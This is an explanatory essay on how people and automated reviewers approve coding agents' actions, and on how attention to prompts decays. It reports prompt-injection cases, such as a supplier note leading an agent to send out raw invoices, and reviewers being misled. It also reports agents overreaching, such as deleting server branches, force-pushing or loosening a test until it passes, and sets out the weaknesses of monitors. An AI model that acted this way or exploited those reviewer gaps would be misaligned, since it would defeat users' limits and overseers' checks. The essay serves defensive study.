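Neither article mentions tenure. A provider could perhaps argue that the "context of use" includes who is supervising, and design lighter checks for qualified staff. A deployer could reasonably treat long service as some evidence of competence. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources, but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. If the provider's instructions require a person to approve a decision, a deployer probably can't waive that for an employee with ten years' experience. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the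 deployer acts on it. This rule exempts some police and border uses, but not experienced staff.

The law does less to ensure that supervisors stay competent. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the requirement to make supervisors aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Knowing about the bias also doesn't restore a skill that a supervisor has stopped using.

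These oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those that are part of products covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must ensure theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

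Most coding agents will probably fall outside these rules. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that fixes tests in ordinary business software doesn't obviously belong there, but one that ranks job applicants probably does.

### Making a check worth reading

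The main objection to keeping human checks is that people stop reading the prompts. Attention does tend to fall as prompts repeat, and an unread prompt offers no protection. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to keep them alert. She observed that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

One response is to show fewer but more informative prompts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a screen that tells the user what an action would lead to. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The recipient and file name look fine. The new screen quotes the user's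 original restriction and explains that the file contains data from the raw invoices.

The experiment, published in November 2026, had 80 volunteers, with 20 assigned to each of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
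| The same, plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The facts in the log version, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the first screen to about 76% with the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the screen organised this way cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

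These results are preliminary because only 20 people used each screen. The participants were also probably more suspicious than real users, because half of what they saw was malicious. Even with the short description, they refused 8.3% of safe requests, while users of Claude Code and Kiro refuse about 3% of all requests. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly, becomes the main risk when violations are rare. A single session of about 20 minutes can't show whether the new screen would still work after years of use, and the experiment didn't compare experienced users with beginners.

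The better screens also take more time, at 33 seconds each. At that rate, the developer would spend about 92 hours a year on 10,000 prompts, nearly five times as long as at the seven seconds per prompt in the earlier example. Keeping only 500 prompts would reduce that to less than five hours. Better screens therefore support keeping a small number of checks rather than all of them.

The software that prepares these screens can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on one agent, this blocking reduced the runs in which the agent did something unauthorised from 52 out of 120 to 6. It also reduced the legitimate tasks the agent completed from 104 out of 120 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software decide clear cases and sending people the cases with incomplete evidence.

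## The case for automated review in place of the user's approval

A script that clears the customer database does the same damage whether the developer who approves it started last week or three years ago. Whether it should run depends on what it does, what the user asked for, and what the agent can reach from the machine it runs on, so the developer's experience should matter very little. An automated reviewer can apply the same standard to every user's agent, and it doesn't become less careful after many reviews.

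Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all offer automated review in place of the user's approval. Anthropic first released its version as a preview for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*) and later made it the default.

The companies mostly compare automated review with what users actually do, which is to approve nearly everything or turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The companies don't discuss how long people have used their tools, but the argument easily extends to long-time users. The information Anthropic describes giving its reviewer doesn't show how long someone has used Claude Code.

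### How auto mode works

Anthropic designed auto mode so that most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt even in auto mode. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the command run without review.
2. It runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also runs edits to files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
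3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast first check answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first check flags the action, a slower second check reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Its purpose is to rescue harmless actions that the first check was too quick to flag.
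5. If the second check also objects, Claude Code blocks the action, gives the agent the reason, and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. Leaving out tool output protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. A separate scanner checks tool output and warns the agent if it looks suspicious.

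Withholding the agent's explanations and tool output makes the reviewer harder to manipulate but gives it less information. If the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool output, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. It missed the fewest cases when it was given only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions users had clearly asked for. Anthropic has since restored a few facts. For example, the reviewer now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

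Auto mode also suspends broad allow rules such as `node *`, however long the user has had them, because they would let the commands most capable of damage skip the reviewer. A developer who trusted such commands enough to save that rule months ago would still have the database script reviewed. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user leaves auto mode.

Narrow rules remain in effect, which leaves a small gap because a command can match a rule and still end with a destructive argument. Anthropic describes a setting that closes most of this gap by sending almost every shell command to the reviewer, though this adds some delay.

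### Cleaning up old branches

In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, stored on the developer's own machine, a shared server, or both. Claude listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, listing the branches should pass the first check because it changes nothing. The delete command should fail that check and go to the second, which compares the command with the request. Deleting branches from the server is destructive, and the user may have meant only the local copies, so the reviewer blocks the command. The agent might then delete some old local branches or ask which branches the user meant. If the user answers "delete feature-login and feature-search from the server", the reviewer should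 allow exactly that, because the message specifically describes the action.

An independent test suggests that auto mode often doesn't work as Anthropic intends. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each task had a reference answer that defined what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these figures aren't a fair ranking.

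The test is harsh because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without mentioning that it was allowed to delete only that user's own files. A reviewer can't enforce an unstated limit, although a cautious one might have blocked the deletion until the user clarified.

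Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
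| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers aren't fully consistent. In three passes with the same original requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. But stating the limits had an effect much too large to be noise. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. The agents also behaved better when the limits were stated from the start, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs.

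Experience helps here when it teaches users to write precise instructions, which a tenure rule doesn't measure. A developer who writes "delete only my own merged branches, and only on this machine" will get both a safer agent and a more accurate reviewer than one who writes "clean up old branches", regardless of how many years either has practiced. A beginner can learn to write such instructions in an afternoon.

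### How Codex and Kiro differ

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would otherwise have stopped for the user's approval, mostly requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would all have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

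Kiro's "Approve for me" sends an automated reviewer any action that the user's own rules don't cover. In a week of use inside Amazon, Giri and Raina found that the rules covered around 70% of actions. The reviewer handled about 97% of the rest without asking the user, passed 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Users were therefore asked about roughly 60 of every 10,000 actions, compared with about 1,580 under Kiro's old prompts, though that figure comes from a different group of users.

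| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Shell commands, web requests and most actions that reach outside the project | Mostly requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Actions that none of the user's rules cover |
| Possible decisions | Allow or block | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Returns to asking after 3 steps in a row with a blocked action |

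Codex's reviewer also sees the agent's visible messages and tool output, which Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer. This gives Codex's reviewer more information to judge by, but also more material that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands.

Kiro's third option, asking the user when the reviewer isn't sure, depends on the user's judgment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, an automated reviewer correctly referred all seven to the user, but users blocked only 54% of them, compared with 60% in a group that was asked about every action.

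The reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people didn't answer the remaining ones any better. Some of the approvals are understandable, since the unrequested action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The participants also had nothing real at stake, and developers might be stricter about their own code. Still, a reviewer that refers hard cases to the user depends on the user's judgement in the very cases where automated review was meant to reduce that dependence.

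### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, which it treated as harmless. The second was 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

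| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts unnecessary blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the first check caught. Anthropic accepted that trade because people would go back to using no checks if the tool blocked one in twelve harmless actions.

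The 17% miss rate is the most important number here and also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. OpenAI's comparable miss rate is just under 10%, but it was measured on artificial cases.

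Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. The developer with 10,000 prompts a year stops 4 of the 10 dangerous actions. An automated reviewer that catches 83% would stop about 8, but would also wrongly block about 40 safe actions. A developer who could reliably stop 9 would do better without the automated reviewer, but would have to stay that careful through all 10,000 prompts.

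In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main project). That request didn't give permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. In other cases, the reviewer treated an earlier approval as consent to a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

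A different weakness appears when the text of a command doesn't show what the command will do. Auto mode's reviewer can take account of a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session. But if `reset-db.js` was already in the project, the reviewer receives neither its contents nor the configuration file that points it at the customer database. It then has no more information than a developer who reads only the approval prompt.

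*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of tasks when there was no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on other companies' models, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Even a better reviewer model would not have seen the tool's hidden code.

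Caper, an automated review system, takes a snapshot of a sealed workspace, runs the command there, and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the snapshot. This reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the same commands when their tools were harmless. In one task, a routine database update also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update it needed.

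Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the sealed workspace, so it disables the network and reports attempted connections. The script aimed at the customer database would probably fail to connect, and the reviewer would see what it had tried to reach. This seems a more promising defence than having a person or a machine guess what a command does from its name.

Auto mode doesn't guard against poor work. It doesn't review edits inside the project, so it won't stop an agent from loosening a test until it passes, and somebody still has to read the code to catch that.

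### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of approval in actual use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from account holders who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

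Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. People who opted for auto mode may have worked on safer projects, written clearer requests or kept better backups. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that broad allow rules let through without a prompt. Anthropic ran the analysis and published it in the post announcing auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in the result.

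Looking only at flagged sessions creates a further problem. The share of all sessions with serious harm is

$$\text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flagged sessions with serious harm}$$

Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of sessions in both modes. Serious harm would then be found in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.024% of auto mode sessions. If they flagged 3% of auto mode sessions but still 1% of manual ones, the auto mode rate would be 0.072%, and manual approval would look safer. The ranking reverses once auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely as manual ones to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

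Only fairly large differences in users, tasks or flagging would reverse a gap of this size, so the result is modest evidence for auto mode. It can't show how auto mode compares with careful review, because the manual group includes everyone who used manual approval, whether or not they reviewed carefully. Outside firms have also tested auto mode with deliberate attacks, and Anthropic has strengthened it in response.

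Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The automated reviewer misses roughly one overreaching action in six, which is tolerable when a mistake leads to an hour of rework but not when it destroys the customer database. A person reviewing a single production change can also open the configuration file and check which database the script will clear.

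Users can keep such checks by writing an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt before the reviewer gets involved. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss variants of it. A rule for `git push` doesn't catch `git -C <dir> push`, though a custom script that inspects the whole command can. The user still has to approve some actions, but the requirement depends on the kind of action rather than the user's record.

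### Isolation as a substitute for prompts

Sometimes the agent's environment makes review unnecessary. If the agent works in a container that holds only a copy of the test database and cannot reach the live one, `reset-db.js` cannot destroy anything of value, and a beginner can let it run as freely as an expert.

Practitioners seem to reason this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% said the same when the agent's access had clear bounds. These answers show what people are willing to allow, not whether their environments were isolated.

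Isolation accounts for most of the reduction in approval requests to the user in Codex. In OpenAI's illustration, about 93% of actions never left the sandbox. OpenAI therefore tells users who see too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for example by adding a scratch folder that the agent may write to. It warns against teaching the reviewer to approve a constant stream of harmless requests.

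Useful work often needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any network access weakens the isolation. A container that holds the password to the live database doesn't protect that database, even if its settings show it as isolated. The boundary can also be in the wrong place. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but the developer didn't want.

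Isolation is probably the best answer to prompt fatigue for tasks that fit inside a boundary, because it works even when both the user and the reviewer make a mistake. It doesn't cover the smaller set of actions that have to reach outside that boundary.

### Learning from past choices

Some researchers propose having software predict the user's answer to each request. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations, such as booking a flight. They then trained a system to predict each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and from the answers of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when its confidence was highest. Without any earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and a handful of them raised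 it noticeably.

A prediction counts as "right" here if it matched what the person chose, whether or not the choice was wise. The same study found that people often granted more access than was appropriate, and a perfect predictor would make the same mistakes on their behalf.

Hedwig, which also learns from past approvals, has the same weakness. In their evaluation, Shukla and colleagues gave it a simulated developer's history and had it infer that the developer preferred fewer check-ins if they had approved at least 90% of requests. Claude Code's users as a whole would easily meet that threshold.

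Hedwig has some protection against this. Users can set hard limits, such as never writing to the production configuration folder, that no number of approvals will relax. It also still checks in when it first reads a file or changes how other programs connect to the code. In a test with 11 changes, it checked in 4 times with a permissive simulated developer, although another AI model rated none of those check-ins as necessary. With a cautious simulated developer, it checked in on all 4 changes that the model rated as needing approval. The test shows that Hedwig adapts to a user's history, but no real developers took part, so it doesn't show whether adapting makes anyone safer.

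If an agent learns permissions from past approvals, its oversight can still loosen the longer someone uses it. Longer use gives it more approvals to learn from, and the later ones may be the least considered. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Refusals are probably better evidence than approvals, because a user who says no has usually noticed something. A system could use past refusals to tighten its checks while giving past approvals very little weight. It would eliminate fewer prompts than Hedwig is designed to, but a user couldn't loosen its checks just by approving requests out of habit.

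## The case for testing supervisors instead of counting their hours

Planted tests can help estimate how many dangerous requests a developer has approved, which usage logs can't show. A planted test is a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, inserted to see whether the supervisor stops it. Whoever inserts it knows the right answer. On this view, developers should earn latitude by catching planted tests, however long they have used the agent.

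Airports already test security staff this way, and medical schools reduce supervision as trainees show what they can do. No coding agent appears to combine both practices.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Guns and bombs hardly ever turn up in hand luggage, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag.

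In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners (the officers who read the scans). The system added a fake item to 2.9% of scans. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button and learned at once whether it was a test. The screener then checked the same bag again without the fake item or, if it wasn't a test, staff searched the bag or tested it for traces of explosives. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a screener who doesn't respond to a fake item in time also gets a message about the miss.

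The European Union's 2015 aviation security rules, since amended, forbid any advance sign that a test is coming. They also require each screener to log in individually, so that every hit or miss counts towards that screener's score.

Airport screeners can lose the right to screen if they perform poorly, however long they have served. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they can resume screening. The EU rules also require X-ray operators to recertify at least every three years, and those who fail lose their authorisation. In the United States, screeners must pass a review every year to keep their jobs, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the federal government's auditor.

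The scores seem to reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle such items through security in their bags. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching the auditor were nearly 50% higher. Screeners caught 79% of the auditors' items, a lower share than they caught of the projected images. The score is therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstates how many real weapons they would find. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

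It is less clear that the tests make screeners better. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just learned the images. They also had no comparison airport without the system.

### Supervision lightened task by task

Airports use tests to decide who may keep screening bags, but a high score doesn't let anyone check fewer of them. Medical training is a better model for granting latitude. Many programmes divide the work into "entrustable professional activities", such as taking a patient's history, and supervisors decide how much independence a trainee should have in each.

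*Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities*, which covers medical radiation technologists in Taiwan, gives a typical supervision scale. The trainee first watches, then works alongside a supervisor, then works alone with the supervisor standing by. At the next three levels, the supervisor checks the work afterwards, first every item, then only the key items, then key items only if needed. Finally, the trainee works independently and then teaches others. *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training* describes a similar progression for German students, who by the end of their final year can do some activities unsupervised, with a supervisor still available at a distance.

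The amount of supervision also depends on the case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student taking a history from a 29-year-old with a cough. The supervisor might rely on the student's account afterwards, but might want to be in the room if the patient were 49 and also had chest pain.

These judgements are far from exact. The same paper says that supervisors often make them implicitly and under pressure from the needs of the service, and *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports no gold standard for when to entrust a task. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* compared the independence supervisors granted students with the students' skill ratings. Where supervisors trusted students to work unsupervised, 83–94% of the ratings,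 depending on the activity, were advanced or close to it. The link was much less clear at intermediate levels of independence. In written documentation, 41% of students whose findings all still needed double-checking were also rated advanced or close to it.

A medical supervisor can watch the trainee work, but usually nobody watches a developer answer permission prompts. A coding agent would therefore need planted tests to provide similar observations.

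### What a scheme for coding agents could look like

Two recent reports propose testing the people who review agents' work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, suggests inserting known-bad outputs or replays of near misses among the requests sent to reviewers for approval. For a replay, people would first judge the case with plenty of time, and the test would then measure how many reviewers reach the same answer under a normal workload. If reviewers are overloaded, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

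Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose similar tests for staff who review agents inside AI companies. They cite as precedents airport screening and clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They say no company has run such a test on its human reviewers, or at least published one. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also lists "mystery shopping" with misleading information in *Human review* as an option for checking people who review automated decisions.

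None of these proposals would give a reviewer more latitude for a good score. In a scheme that did, the harness that runs a coding agent's commands would occasionally show the developer a dangerous request that the agent had never made. The request would have no real command behind it, so approving it would only record a miss. The developer would then see an explanation, and the agent would continue its task. Any automated reviewer also in use would have to pass the test on to the developer. The EU has a similar rule for airports, where software that automatically clears simple scans may not clear one containing a test image.

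The developer would earn latitude separately for each type of action, whereas a tenure rule treats all actions alike. Good results on package installations might reduce the prompts for installing packages, but wouldn't affect the prompts for database commands.

Latitude would expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, or when the agent's model changed, because a developer who knows how one model fails may not know how the next one fails. The EU's rules for explosive detection dogs are similar. A dog and its handler need approval both individually and as a team, and the approval lasts at most 12 months. A handler with a new dog would presumably need a new team approval.

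If the developer failed too many tests, the prompts for that class of action would return until the developer had passed more. A single failure might be bad luck, so the threshold would have to allow for chance.

| Part of the scheme | Already in use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tests | Airport screening, and a planted command in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers | Routine tests of people who approve agents' actions |
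| Latitude by class of action | Medical training, and allow rules and Hedwig, which don't test the user | Latitude that depends on a developer's test results |
| Expiry | Recertification of airport screeners | Expiry when an agent's model changes |
| Withdrawal after misses | Retraining for low-scoring screeners | Return of prompts after a developer misses tests |

### What a good score would justify

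Rewarding developers for good results by removing their prompts is a problem, because prompts do the most good when the developer reviewing them catches most dangerous requests.

Suppose one developer refuses 90% of dangerous requests and another refuses 40%. Each faces 10 dangerous requests a year, including 3 in a class that the scheme would exempt. If watching the agent stops only 10% of the exempted actions, the first developer goes from stopping 9 dangerous actions a year to stopping 6.6, on average, and the second goes from 4 to 3.1. The better supervisor loses more than twice as much protection, although extra time for the remaining prompts might make up for some of the loss.

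The test therefore has to measure how well the developer supervises without the prompt. During a trial period on the looser setting, the harness could show a planted action as though the agent were carrying it out, and record whether the developer interrupted. This would measure how many dangerous actions people stop by watching, which Anthropic's study of interruptions didn't do. A developer who did well would have shown the skill the looser setting requires. Fast, irreversible actions should probably keep their prompts whatever the score, because an interruption would come too late.

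### Recognising the tests

People may learn to recognise the tests instead of the danger. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected test images from their own airport. By their ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. That share depended heavily on where the system placed the weapon. It was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag.

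A planted command could look just as odd. If the agent is fixing a date format and suddenly asks to delete a customer table, most developers will suspect a test. Replays of real near misses would be more convincing, but they would need adapting to the developer's project. The database script is especially hard to imitate because the danger is in a configuration file. A careful developer would open that file, so the harness would have to show a convincing fake version of it. Visibly dangerous commands are much easier to plant, but passing those tests is weak evidence that a developer would catch the harder cases.

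Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The airport results suggest that an inflated score can still distinguish better supervisors from worse ones. But a developer who stops 90% of planted commands may stop noticeably fewer real ones, so the score shouldn't be read as a catch rate.

### Changes in behaviour

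Frequent tests are partly meant to change behaviour, since they make threats appear more often and remind people to look. They can also teach bad habits. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that an image wasn't a test may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A developer could make the same mistake by refusing a command, learning that it wasn't a test, and then approving it.

Penalties make this worse. At one airport, the security company began imposing unpaid hours or lower pay on guards who scored below 80%. Around the same time, the test images started to include everyday items such as nail files. Guards responded by pressing the button for nearly every bag, and they kept doing so after the penalties ended.

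A score based only on hits would reward refusing everything, so a scheme for coding agents should also count refusals of safe requests. Developers have less reason than the guards to refuse everything, because they would delay their own work, while the guards mostly delayed passengers.

### Time and consent

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a developer with 10,000 prompts a year would see about 290 tests. If each took 33 seconds, as decisions did with the most effective screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the tests would take less than three hours a year.

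The extra work of testing is harder to justify once most prompts are gone. A developer with 500 prompts a year would see only about 15 tests at the same rate, while the airport needed about 100 to give a screener even a rough individual score. Testing five classes of action separately could require 500 tests, as many as the developer's real prompts. Some tests could take place in separate practice sessions, which the EU rules allow for screeners, but developers would then know they were being tested.

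Someone also has to maintain the tests and use the results. GAO found that US airports' projection data were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and that the agency in charge did no national analysis of the data it had. A coding agent could record results automatically, but a company could still ignore them.

Secret tests could feel like a trick, especially if an employer sees the scores. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring their performance, and a coding agent could likewise tell users about the tests without saying when they would come. Users who still objected could often switch to a mode with no prompts, as many already have. Testing is therefore most practical in organisations where administrators control the settings.

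### Relaxing after the reward

A developer may pay attention only until the prompts disappear. The airport data can't show how likely this is, because screeners don't get lighter duties for good scores. It would help to keep testing developers after giving them more latitude, as airports do with experienced staff. The patent *Threat image projection system* describes keeping experienced users proficient as one of the system's purposes, along with training new ones.

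For a developer on a looser setting, the continuing tests would have to appear among the actions that run without a prompt. If the developer stopped noticing the tests, the prompts would return. It might take several missed tests to bring them back, and a real dangerous action could get through in the meantime. The scheme would therefore be safest for actions that the developer could undo.

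## Whether attention to prompts survives repetition

A developer who approves a dangerous command after hundreds of harmless ones may be tired from a long session (the vigilance decrement). They may also have stopped noticing a prompt that always looks the same (habituation), or stopped expecting danger because it rarely appears (the rare-target effect). Psychologists study these lapses separately, and the remedies differ. For example, a break can restore a tired person's attention, but they may still miss a dangerous command because such commands are rare.

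### Watching for a long time

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to miss more rare signals the longer they keep watch. Research on it began in the Second World War, when British aircrews hunting German submarines missed more radar signals as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his best-known experiment, the clock test, in 1948.

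Shalev describes the design in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move one step around a blank white dial every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps, it jumped two steps at once, and they had to report the jump. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then more slowly. People who took a break recovered completely. In another version of the experiment, participants got a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, since *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports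 that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

People who miss signals late in a watch may still be able to see them as well as before. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well someone can tell a signal from everything else, from the criterion, how much evidence they want before reporting one. The National Academies conclude that the decline in detection often comes from a stricter criterion, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies in which a stricter criterion and momentary lapses reliably predicted the decline, but falling sensitivity didn't. A developer with a stricter criterion might notice that a command looks odd and approve it anyway.

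### Seeing the same warning again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly. It depends more on the number of exposures than on hours of watching. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling with later ones.

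Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *Tuning out security warnings*. Attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week but recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones heeded permission warnings less and less. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks.

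The largest set of real decisions comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which counted how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through only 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, but 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. The malware warnings were almost always right, while harmless but badly configured sites triggered many of the SSL warnings, so people evidently can take a warning seriously when it is usually right.

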